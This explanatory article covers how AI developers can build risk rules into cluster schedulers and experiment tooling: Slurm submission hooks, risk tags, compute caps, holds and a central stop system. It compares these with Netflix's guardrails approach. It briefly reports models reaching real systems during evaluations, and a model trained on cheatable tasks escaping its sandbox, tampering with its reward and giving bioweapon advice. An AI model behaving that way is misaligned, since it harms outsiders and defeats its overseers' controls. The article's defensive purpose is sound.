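# Encoding Research Risk Rules into Cluster Job Schedulers and Experiment Tooling

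## How an experiment reaches the cluster and where a rule can stop it

AI developers train and test their models on clusters, large groups of computers that many researchers share. A researcher submits each unit of work, such as a training run or an evaluation, as a job to a scheduler, the software that determines when and on which machines the job runs. Slurm is a common scheduler in research computing. Kubernetes schedules containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.

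A large developer runs more jobs than its staff could review one at a time, so a rule that depends on someone reading every request will often go unapplied. One answer is policy as code, in which engineers write the rule as a versioned, testable file that a machine executes. For example, "Ask before you give a model internet access" becomes "If the network field is open and the approval field is empty, do not start the job." *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms for putting AI principles into practice, including policy as code. In the arrangement it describes, a policy engine (a program such as Open Policy Agent that evaluates rules against data) checks settings and monitoring results, and the pipeline blocks a model update that fails. That rule controls what enters production, but an experiment can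 cause harm well before that stage. The review also found that many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, while fewer test them in realistic conditions.

### One fine-tuning job, from command to results

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune (further train) an existing language model to make it better at repairing software bugs. The researcher uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A task and its scoring rule together form an RL environment.

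An experiment starts as a configuration file that specifies the starting model, the RL environments, the grader, the tools the model may use, whether those tools can reach the internet, and how many processors the run needs and for how long. While the file is on the researcher's machine, software can do little more than warn. A test can point out a missing field or an odd value, but the researcher can ignore it. Defaults have more effect than checks at this stage. If the template leaves the network closed, someone has to deliberately edit the file to open the network, and most bug-fixing jobs give no reason to. Such a default is a guardrail, an automatic limit that lets ordinary work proceed without a request for permission.

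A site can first refuse a job at submission, since jobs reach the cluster through the scheduler (a researcher who can log in to a machine directly bypasses it). Slurm lets a site attach a submission hook, which is the site's own code that runs on every request before the scheduler accepts it. The equivalent step in Kubernetes is admission control. This code can refuse the request, change it, accept it with a warning, or accept it and hold it. The request contains the submitter's name, the project, the number of machines, the time limit, any labels and usually a short launch script. The script often just points to the configuration file, so the code cannot read the reward, the dataset or the tools unless the developer's tooling copies those fields into the request.

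An accepted job waits in the queue for minutes or sometimes days. A hold keeps it there until a person or program releases it. A gate, a point where work stops until a person approves it, wastes no computation at this stage because the job has not started. The queue also leaves time for slower checks. A program can open the configuration file, look up who owns the dataset and ask a second researcher to confirm. The file may change between the check and the launch, so a careful design stores a digital fingerprint of the approved file and compares it again when the job starts.

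At launch, the scheduler assigns machines, runs setup scripts on them and starts the program, which loads the model's weights (the numbers produced by training). This is the first point at which a check can test the real environment instead of a description of it. For example, a setup script can try to reach an outside address and abort the job if it succeeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside organisations testing its pre-release models with reduced safeguards should take a similar precaution, running cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and verifying that configuration before every evaluation. The system that stores the weights can also block a job by denying it access to them. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), would make access to weights temporary and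 require more than one person to authorise it.

Software can check the most information while the job is running, including network traffic, processor use, the reward at each step, and the transcript of what the model wrote and did. Some of this is already collected by an experiment tracker, a program that stores each run's settings and measurements so that researchers can compare runs. At this stage, software can warn the job's owner, pause or kill the job, or block a single action within it. After incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its internal evaluations that blocks an attempted escape from the test environment before the action executes, ends the task and alerts a person. A false positive, or a flag on a harmless job, does more harm at this stage than at submission, where the researcher only has to resubmit, because killing a job on its third day loses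 all work since its last saved state.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that connects every research workload in which a model generates output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine denies all requests from connected jobs until service returns.

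So the stop withdraws a job's permission to generate text but lets it keep its machines. This is enough to halt the bug-fixing job, because reinforcement learning cannot continue without new attempts from the model. A job that learns only from fixed examples generates no text while it trains, so stopping it would presumably require a different mechanism.

When a job ends, it leaves saved copies of the model (checkpoints), logs and scores. The scores usually come from an evaluation harness, a program that runs a model through a set of tasks and marks the answers. By then it is too late to refuse the experiment, but software can run further tests and lock the checkpoint so that no later job can load it. The lock matters because one model's output can be used to train another. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for training pipelines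 in which staff can easily find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, and remove the effects if necessary.

All of this depends on the records existing. With default logging, the system keeps them for every run unless an authorised person turns logging off. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI models analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.

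### Declared, configured and observed facts

A check can rely on what the submitter declares, what the configuration contains, or what the running system does. These can differ, as they did in three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had left the connection open. A check that relied on the declaration would have missed the open connection, which a single test connection would have detected.

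Declarations are still worth collecting. A risk tag is a required label in which the submitter states what kind of risk a job carries. It can hold information that no setting contains, above all the purpose of the experiment, but people guess, forget, or copy the label from last week's job.

Configured facts are exact and easy to test, but a rule can test only the fields that exist. A configuration file also covers only the layer its author wrote, and shared code underneath can do something else. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations in the software stack for its production environments, which someone reading one researcher's settings might well have missed.

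Observed facts are the most accurate, but they come last, after the job has started. It is probably sensible to combine them with configured facts, as OpenAI has done for internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containment in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training runs without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

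### Five kinds of research risk

A model in training or under test may act on systems outside its experiment. Examples include the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and one at OpenAI the same month that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

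Mistakes in the training signal are harder to notice, because the job finishes normally with good scores even though the model has learned something nobody intended from the reward or the data. Accidental training on the chain of thought is one example, and it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Extra checking does not always find more of these mistakes. Anthropic ran an additional oversight process over a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards, but stopped running it routinely after it found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught.

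A run may also grow larger than anyone approved. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a fair estimate can be made from the configuration before the job starts. Suppose the bug-fixing job requests 64 processors for 48 hours (172,800 seconds), each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reaches 40% of that peak in practice. It will use 64 × 172,800 × 0.4 × 10^15, or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. It is harder to detect a large run split into ten modest jobs that continue one another's training.

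Experiments can produce dangerous capabilities, or a readiness to use them, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic did so on purpose when it trained a large model on 80 real RL environments where a model could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the trained model would break out of its sandbox, tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic wanted to learn what such training does, which is a good reason to run the experiment. But the settings for a job like this (a model, a list of environments and a reward) have the same form as those for the bug-fixing job.

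Finally, researchers sometimes need models with the safeguards removed, for instance to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. This becomes a problem when that access spreads or outlasts its purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes other failures that the company disclosed in August 2026, including one that involved unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic is now building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

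For each risk, a check would look for different signs:

| Risk | Declared by the submitter | Contained in the configuration | Observed in the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontained model actions | Whether the job needs the internet | Network setting, list of tools | Outbound connections, probing of the sandbox |
| Mistakes in the training signal | What the reward should encourage | Grader's inputs, sign of the reward | Reward that rises while real success does not |
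| Runs larger than approved | Expected size, approved budget | Processors multiplied by time limit | FLOP used, summed over linked jobs |
| Dangerous capabilities | Purpose of the experiment | Names of datasets and environments | Evaluation scores of each checkpoint |
| Safeguards removed | Reason for the exemption | Model version, filters on or off | Which model answered, and whether filters ran |

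### Why published safety policies stop short of the single experiment

AI companies publish rules about severe risks, usually in a document called a frontier safety policy or framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists nine shared elements, including capability thresholds (in nine of the policies), safeguards on deployed models (in all twelve) and conditions for halting development (in eight). Approval of individual jobs is not one of the shared elements.

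Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits the pattern. A table pairs each capability threshold with protections, and periodic reports assess the risks of models in use. A designated officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't list which experiments count as relevant. Laws work at a similar level. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) covers rules in California, New York and the European Union that require plans and reports on the internal use of models. It advises a new report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic's legislative proposal (June 2026) would place duties on developers who meet a revenue or spending test and whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is more than 2,000 times the computation that the bug-fixing job uses.

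Working at this level is reasonable because a model's capabilities limit the harm it can cause, and companies can measure them at intervals, whereas experiments change daily. But this approach leaves a gap between measurements. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that AI systems pursuing unintended goals could cause harm during internal use, and even during training or fine-tuning, when a test before release would come too late.

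An engineer also can't translate a published policy directly into scheduler rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A submission check needs a field, a value and the name of someone who can approve an exception, all of which company staff have to supply.

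OpenAI has moved closer to rules for individual training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and IT之家 reports that each of several senior managers could veto the run. The proposal covers a developer's most advanced training runs but not the many smaller jobs around them.

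No AI developer appears to have published the rules its schedulers apply when a researcher submits a job, though such a document may exist outside the well-known policies. The nearest public equivalent, Control Room, acts on jobs that are already running. Companies have some reason to keep these rules private. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. The evidence on job-level rules therefore comes from general software practice, where engineers have documented similar controls in detail, and from incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026.

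## Netflix and the case for guardrails instead of gates

In the early 2010s, Netflix had too few reviewers for the number of changes its engineers made. They changed the streaming service in production many times a day, while the usual security review process had developed for products that changed a few times a year. Jason Chan joined in 2011, later led the security team, and retired in 2021. He moved the team from approving changes to building defaults and limits that applied without anyone's approval.

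Before joining Netflix, Chan consulted for Microsoft in the years after Bill Gates's 2002 memo put security ahead of new features, according to Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering*. Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a project stops to wait for the result of a design review, an analysis of likely attacks or a penetration test (a simulated attack). VMware, where Chan led security from 2009, updated its online services once a month. Each release required 12 to 18 hours of downtime, 50 to 60 people in a room and a Word document of more than 100 pages. Netflix was already releasing code dozens of times a day when he arrived, and thousands of times a day by 2015, according to TechWell's *How Netflix Handles DevOps, Automation, and Security* (2015). Chan introduced the phrase "guardrails, not gates" in a 2013 talk.

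The phrase comes from traffic control. A guardrail keeps cars from going off the edge without stopping traffic, unlike a toll booth, which stops every car until someone decides whether it may go on.

### What the security team built

Chan's team put most of its effort into a "paved road", a set of well-supported tools for common problems that engineers could use or ignore. One was Lemur, which issues and renews the certificates that encrypted connections depend on. Few engineers had any reason to decline it. Chan explained in *Developer Empathy With Jason Chan*, an interview on The Secure Developer podcast, that those who did had to choose a certificate supplier, set up the certificate and remember to renew it.

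In *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, Bengtson and McPeak describe how Netflix gave every new application a base set of permissions that covered 90% to 95% of what developers usually needed. A program called Repokid then watched which permissions the application used and removed the rest. An application its owners had forgotten would gradually lose all its permissions without anyone requesting a review.

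Netflix put automated checks in Spinnaker, the tool its engineers used to release nearly everything. Spinnaker gave each application its own role (a named set of permissions) and blocked attempts to launch one application with another's role. Previously, an engineer in a hurry could borrow a colleague's wider permissions. The checks worked much like a submission hook on a research cluster, and both are effective because almost all work passes through one system. The rollout broke some things, including a database.

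Other tools reported problems without stopping anyone. Security Monkey scanned the company's cloud accounts and flagged risky settings to the security team. Another system collected findings from many scanners and gave each application's owner a short list of what to fix.

Thomas (2022) reports in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* that an engineer could by then go from an empty project to a working, internet-accessible application with a secure login in under ten minutes, usually without manual security review. In *The Show Must Go On*, Hasnain quotes a Netflix account of saving days, if not weeks, on each application.

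Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the tools, and it supports claims about speed better than claims about security. In at least one real test, an outside researcher seeking a bug bounty from Netflix tricked an application into handing over its credentials and tried them from his own machine. The requests failed because the credentials worked only from inside Netflix's environment. The company offered him more money to get around the restriction, and his attempts set off many alerts. According to a summary in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Netflix engineers have also acknowledged that self-service guidance did not work on its own, which they learned from interviews with engineers.

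### Why review queues fail

The argument for guardrails starts from the number of people needed to review every change. A company that released 200 changes a day and spent half an hour reviewing each would need 100 hours of review a day, or more than twelve full-time reviewers, and twice as many if releases doubled. Chan takes it as given that a central team must grow more slowly than the company it serves. Singhal (2018), in *Embracing DevOps as a Security Professional*, adds that the Netflix security team could not even know about everything engineers released.

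Review delays grow faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle 16 requests a day and 12 arrive. If arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from request to answer of 1/(16 − 12) days, or a quarter of a working day. If requests rise by a quarter, to 15 a day, the average becomes 1/(16 − 15), or a full day, which is four times as long.

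Chan warns that developers who find security work disruptive will look for ways to avoid the security team. Researchers who have to wait for approval on a cluster might describe a new experiment as a continuation of an approved one, or run it inside a session that is already open. Most jobs that reach the gate would then come from people careful enough to submit them.

A default applies even to work that nobody thought to submit. For AI research, this is probably the most important part of the argument, because a researcher may not know that an experiment is risky. A rule such as "request a review if your job could reach outside systems" depends on the researcher recognising that possibility, while a template that leaves the network closed protects even a researcher who never considered it.

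### What surveys found about outside approval

In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work together and release small changes often. DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud, has studied DevOps through annual surveys, which include questions about who approves changes. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), an early survey in the series, drew on more than 9,200 responses. According to Jez Humble's summary in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), the survey found that, compared with review by colleagues, approval by an outside board slowed delivery significantly and did almost nothing to improve stability.

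DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) revisited the question in a survey of almost 1,000 people. It sorted teams into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a finished change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It found support for the idea that more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and a larger batch does more damage when it fails. Teams that clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

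These figures can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA surveyed people at one point in time and recruited them through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already favour DevOps. Cause may also run the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often react to failed releases by adding approvals. That would produce a correlation between boards and failures even if the boards were harmless. Part of the 2.6 also follows almost by definition, because waiting for a board lengthens the time a change takes to go live, one of the four measures. The finding on failed changes is more informative because it goes against the main reason for having a board.

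The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, from over one million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that the FCA found approval boards had passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards had not rejected a single change all year. A high approval rate could mean that boards approve changes with little scrutiny, or that teams prepare carefully because they expect a review. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow, so its review doesn't support dropping oversight altogether.

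The evidence counts against sending every change to a board. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that this had no correlation with availability or the rate of failed changes, although effective change management in general was associated with much better availability. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, records that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. On this evidence, a developer that required approval for a small share of its experiments would have little reason to expect the slowdown associated with universal review.

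### Harm that nobody can roll back

All of these studies concern software that engineers can usually repair. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to fix or reverse it, so a five-minute fault and a disaster each count as one failure. Chan's approach also relied on repair. He told The Secure Developer that no team can prevent everything, and that being good at detecting and fixing problems in production lets a company move fast. But nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and if a model breaks into another company's systems, as happened during evaluations in 2026, ending the job does not undo the intrusion.

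This is a serious objection to copying Netflix's monitoring tools, but a weaker one to guardrails in general. Irreversible harm is a reason to act before the job starts, but software can do that too. A scheduler can refuse to run jobs that combine an open network with access to the newest weights, which prevents the harm without making anyone wait for a reviewer. Netflix did something similar with payment-card data, which it also could not have recovered after a leak, by keeping it in a separate account that almost nobody could enter.

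Human review is worth the delay when software can't make the decision and a mistake would be permanent. Let *p* be the chance that a request would cause harm that the automatic controls miss, *d* the chance that a reviewer would notice, *L* the irreversible loss, and *c* the cost of the review, including the wait. The review is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful in this way, reviewers notice half of those, and a review costs $200. The irreversible loss would then have to exceed $400,000 to justify reviewing each request. The bug-fixing job described earlier uses 64 processors for 48 hours, so at $3 per processor-hour a ruined run wastes about $9,000, far too little to justify a review. The loss from a stolen frontier model would be many times the threshold. The inputs are guesses, and *p* is especially hard to estimate for an event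 that has never happened, but *L* varies so much between experiments that even rough estimates would be enough to decide whether most of them need review.

A mistake can also stop being reversible. Deleting a checkpoint that has learned to cheat solves the problem only if no other job has used it to generate training data. It may therefore make sense to let the first job run freely and put the gate where its output leaves the project.

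### Experiments that leave the paved road

A paved road works best when many people have similar needs. According to tl;dr sec, Netflix gave its fullest support to the most common languages and frameworks, but a researcher is often trying something that no one has tried. Google Cloud classifies development environments by how uniform they are, and says that in the less uniform ones, developers carry more of the responsibility and central specialists have less control. Research clusters are presumably among the less uniform environments. Thomas lists "paved roads next to steep cliffs" among the ways paved road projects fail, because teams whose work has to be different can quickly feel shut out.

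Still, an experiment is rarely new in every respect. A researcher with an unusual reward function can usually run it in the standard container, with the standard logs and no internet connection. The paved road can standardize those parts and leave the reward function to the researcher. For "power users" who needed broad freedom, Netflix did not review each step. Bengtson and McPeak explain that it gave them their own cloud account so that a compromise there would not spread. The equivalent for research would be a project with few rules, a modest compute cap and no route to production weights. The weak point is the boundary around the project, as OpenAI's incident of July 2026 showed.

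The Netflix approach works less well for research when the risk falls on outsiders. Netflix engineers were free to leave the paved road if they took responsibility for the result, which is reasonable when the result is an expired certificate. A researcher can't take responsibility in that sense for an attack on another company. The experiment template can stay optional, but limits on networks and weights probably have to apply to everyone.

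Netflix also kept human review. Chan compared his system to self-service checkout, where customers can buy most things alone but need staff for alcohol or cigarettes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* similarly recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It favors review by colleagues, because people far from a change may not understand its implications, and leaves larger trade-offs between speed and business risk to boards. A second researcher would often review an experiment better than a committee, though one from the same team may share the team's assumptions and deadline. DORA's 2019 report combines review by colleagues with automatic thresholds. In its example, a check blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs beyond a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. A compute cap on research jobs applies the same idea.

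### Matching the control to the experiment

Chan used "guardrail" broadly enough to include Security Monkey, which never stopped anything. CNCF's *The autonomous enterprise and the four pillars of platform control* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, divides the ground more finely. Its golden paths are supported paths that make the safe choice the easiest one. Guardrails, in its narrower sense, are hard stops that block a forbidden action automatically. Safety nets detect a failure and help people recover, which is where Security Monkey belongs. Manual review, or a manual checkpoint, is for decisions that need human judgement. Applied to experiments, the division might look like this:

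| Control | Effect on a job | Conditions that suit it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported path | Starts with safe settings | Many researchers run similar work | A fine-tuning template with logging on and the network closed |
| Guardrail | Cannot start, or cannot exceed a limit | A setting or measurement reveals the violation, and few legitimate jobs need an exception | Refusing a job that combines the newest weights with an open network |
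| Safety net | Runs until software detects a problem | Staff can stop and undo the harm in time | Pausing a run whose reward rises while its test results fall |
| Manual checkpoint | Waits for a named person | The harm would be permanent and the decision depends on the purpose of the experiment | Approving internet access for a test of hacking ability |

One experiment may need several of these controls. A test of hacking ability could start from a standard template, run under a fixed compute cap with live monitoring, and still wait for someone to approve its connection to the internet.

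The order in which a developer introduces guardrails also matters. Early in his time at Netflix, Chan saw many passwords and keys written directly into code, a well-known security flaw. The company had no supported place to store such secrets, so if he had asked engineers to fix the problem, each team would have invented its own, probably insecure, solution. His team instead extended an existing tool to hold the secrets, then persuaded engineers to adopt it, and only then began reporting violations. An AI developer that wanted to block internet access by default would face the same problem with jobs that download software packages when they start. If it first provided an internal copy of those packages, most of these jobs would no longer need the internet, and the remaining requests for access might be few enough for a person to read.

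## Slurm: required risk tags and compute caps at job submission

On a Slurm cluster, a developer can build both guardrails and manual checkpoints with one short script, a submission hook named job_submit. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, documents the hook in its *Job Submit Plugin API*.

### What the hook can read and change

Slurm's controller, the central program that accepts and schedules jobs, calls the hook whichever command the researcher uses. The common commands are sbatch, which submits a script to run unattended; salloc, which reserves machines for an interactive session; and srun, which starts a program directly. The hook receives the request, the ID of the account that sent it, and a list of the partitions (groups of machines) open to that account. The request can include the job's name, comment, partition, time limit, memory, GPUs (the processors that do most AI training)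 and, for sbatch, the launch script.

The hook runs before Slurm fills in defaults, so any field the researcher left blank is still blank, and a site can require an explicit value. SchedMD gives the example of a script that rejects any job that doesn't state a number of machines.

The script can change fields in the request before it returns success or an error, and Slurm refuses the job if it returns an error. The script can also send the researcher a message, even when Slurm accepts the job, so a site could introduce a new rule as a warning for a few weeks before enforcing it.

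The sample script that SchedMD distributes with Slurm refuses interactive sessions longer than four hours and moves any job that requests GPUs to a GPU partition. It has to check four fields to find these requests, because researchers can request GPUs per machine, task, processor socket or job. A compute cap has to check the same fields and then calculate the total, which is 512 for a job that requests 8 GPUs on each of 64 machines. The script also exempts root, the administrator's account, from every check. A risk rule probably shouldn't copy that exemption, because any automated system that submits jobs as root would bypass the rule.

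Companies that rent out GPU clusters already document similar uses of the hook. According to CoreWeave, a customer's script can limit resources, redirect jobs and require particular fields. TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin* includes an example that requires a comment on every job to track resources. A script could require a risk tag in much the same way.

Users can also change a job after Slurm has accepted it. Slurm runs a second function from the same script whenever someone modifies a job, and the sample script repeats its time-limit check there. Otherwise a researcher could submit a one-hour session and lengthen it while it waited in the queue. Tags need the same protection, because the obvious place to store one is the comment field, which users can clear until the job finishes. The script could refuse such changes, or it could copy each accepted tag into a separate administrator's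 comment, which only a privileged user can clear.

### Keeping the policy apart from the code

Slurm can run several submission plugins, but only one script written in Lua, the small programming language SchedMD recommends for most sites. Risk rules therefore have to share a file with unrelated rules about memory and partitions. It makes sense to keep the permitted tags, the tags that trigger a hold and the compute caps in a separate policy file that the script reads. The safety team can then raise a cap by editing one line, which a colleague can review, without touching the code. Before a new version of the policy file takes effect, a test can run last month's job requests through it and list every job whose outcome would change.

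If the script is invalid when the controller starts, the controller shuts down and the cluster accepts no jobs. If someone breaks the script while the controller is running, Slurm falls back to the last version that worked. This keeps the cluster running, but an old policy could stay in force without anyone noticing. SchedMD describes this fallback only for the script, so the script also needs to handle a missing or damaged policy file, for example by using the last valid copy. Recording the policy's version number with each job would reveal a stale copy.

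### Why the hook has to be fast

The controller runs only one copy of the script at a time and holds internal locks while it runs, so most of the controller's other work has to wait. If a check takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 submissions occupy the controller for 5 seconds. If each check queries a remote database and takes half a second, the same submissions take more than eight minutes. Such delays rule out opening large configuration files over the network or having a language model read the experiment's code.

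Experiment tooling often passes settings through environment variables, named values that a program inherits when it starts. The hook can read these only for jobs submitted with sbatch, because salloc and srun don't send the environment to the controller. If the tooling relied on them to give the hook the model's ID or the network setting, a carelessly written script could treat a missing network setting as a closed network. A tag in the comment field avoids the problem because all three commands support it.

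For an interactive session, the hook approves the machines before the researcher has decided what to run on them. Commands the researcher types later do not go through the hook as new job requests. A site could reasonably give these sessions few GPUs, a short time limit and no access to restricted weights.

Slurm has another hook that runs on the researcher's side, before the request reaches the controller. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* explains that this hook can read all the command's options and the environment, and that it suits slow operations such as checking quotas. It isn't an adequate security control on its own, because a researcher can disable it by supplying a different Slurm configuration file. SchedMD therefore advises sites to enforce any policy they put in this hook in the controller's hook as well. A site can use the researcher-side hook to collect settings and explain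 problems early, and leave the binding decision to the controller. If a binding check is slow, the controller's hook can hold the job while a separate program runs the check.

### Three jobs under one policy

The pseudocode below requires a tag, holds jobs with one particular tag, and limits each submission's GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours requested). The tags and numbers are invented.

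```
POLICY FILE, version 14
  allowed_tags  = standard, cyber-eval, safeguards-off
  held_tags     = safeguards-off
  max_gpu_hours = 20000

Slurm can be configured to check the risk tag in each job's comment field at submission. If the tag is blank or not on the list of allowed tags, Slurm refuses the job and displays the message "Add a risk tag. See the list of tags."

  gpus = total GPUs requested, from all four fields
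  if gpus > 0 and the time limit is blank:
      refuse: "Set a time limit."

  gpu_hours = gpus x hours requested x copies of the job
  if gpu_hours > max_gpu_hours:
      refuse: "Over the limit. Request an exception."

  if tag is in held_tags:
      accept the job, but hold it
  otherwise:
      accept the job
```

The calculation includes copies because Slurm lets a researcher submit many copies of a job in one request. The time limit has to be explicit because Slurm would later replace a blank one with the partition's default.

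The bug-fixing job described earlier uses 64 GPUs for 48 hours. If the researcher forgets the risk tag, Slurm rejects the job within about a second. The researcher adds the "standard" tag and resubmits. The script calculates 3,072 GPU-hours, well under the cap, and the job joins the queue about a minute later than it would have without the rule.

Another researcher wants to measure what a model can do after training has removed its refusals. The job needs 8 GPUs for 6 hours and carries the tag "safeguards-off". It uses only 48 GPU-hours, but the script holds it because of the tag. A Slurm script can hold a job by setting its priority to zero, and the job then waits until an approver releases it.

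The third job is a 72-hour training run on 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It is tagged "standard" and needs 36,864 GPU-hours, so the script rejects it. If the head of the project approves the run, the safety team can add an exception to the policy file, specifying the project, the permitted size and an expiry date. Raising the general cap would be quicker, but the higher cap would apply to everyone and would probably never be lowered.

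A developer could set the cap using its own job records. If it runs 5,000 jobs a month and 1% of them exceed the cap, staff will have about 50 exception requests to read each month. The cap catches typing errors and makes people discuss large runs before they start, but it doesn't stop experiments that are dangerous at a small scale.

### What a risk tag can and cannot establish

The script held the second job only because its owner tagged it correctly. If the owner had put "standard" in the comment field, the job would have started. A tag proves which account submitted which answer and when, but not that the answer is true. Tags still let investigators find every job tagged "cyber-eval" later, and a researcher who has to choose between "standard" and "safeguards-off" learns that the developer treats them differently. However, an optional Slurm feature lets researchers save default values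 for submission options, which makes it even easier to reuse an old tag without thinking.

A tag's wording affects how much it can reveal. "Is this experiment risky?" requires a prediction, while "Does this job run a model without its usual refusals?" has a factual answer that a colleague could check. People are tempted to avoid a tag that delays their jobs, just as they are with a review queue, so a developer that wants people to tag jobs honestly has to release harmless held jobs quickly.

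Software can check some tags against other facts about the job. For example, a job tagged as an evaluation should not write new model weights, and a job tagged as having no internet access should not have an open network. When a tag and a setting imply different restrictions, the stricter one should apply, so a tag should never remove a restriction that follows from a setting.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud providers can probably use billing and basic hardware data to recognise broad types of customer work, such as large-scale training, and to estimate the computation used. Checking the type of training data, or whether a customer ran a particular evaluation, would require access to the customer's code and data. An AI developer has that access on its own cluster, so it can check more than a cloud provider can.

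Checking for the remaining errors requires sampling. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen jobs tagged "standard" and find every tag correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such jobs are mistagged. However, 3% of 4,000 jobs is still 120. Sampling can show whether researchers generally understand the tags, but it is a poor way to find one badly mislabelled experiment.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait as a scheduler rule

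One recent commitment shows how facts and declarations combine in a single rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, would try a short waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A scheduler could apply the rule like this:

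```
if the model is marked "frontier"
and its training ended less than 14 days ago
and the job's purpose is capabilities research:
    refuse
```

The script can calculate a model's age by subtracting the date when training ended, which a model registry can store, from today's date. The developer has to decide which checkpoint marks the end of training, since a model may go through several more rounds of it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more exact starting point for a similar wait, the day the developer files a checkpoint's hash (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor. Any later change to the weights would produce a different hash.

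Staff have to use judgement to decide whether a model advances the frontier, but they can decide once for each model and record the answer. The purpose of the research is harder to record because someone has to declare it for every job. For example, a job might use the new model to write 10,000 programming tasks for reinforcement learning. Researchers might use the tasks to train a model to program better, or to study how models cheat on tests. The model, the number of GPUs and the output format could be identical in both cases. One set of tasks could also serve both purposes, so even an honest researcher might be unsure which tag to choose.

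A stricter default makes the tag less important. Under annawang's proposal, the developer may use a new checkpoint internally during the wait only for safety testing and for further training of the checkpoint itself. Apart from that training, the script would refuse any job that loads the checkpoint without a safety-testing tag, including jobs with a blank tag. Someone still has to judge what counts as safety testing, and the rule also delays uses that have nothing to do with AI research. However, careless mistakes lead to refused jobs, which people notice and correct.

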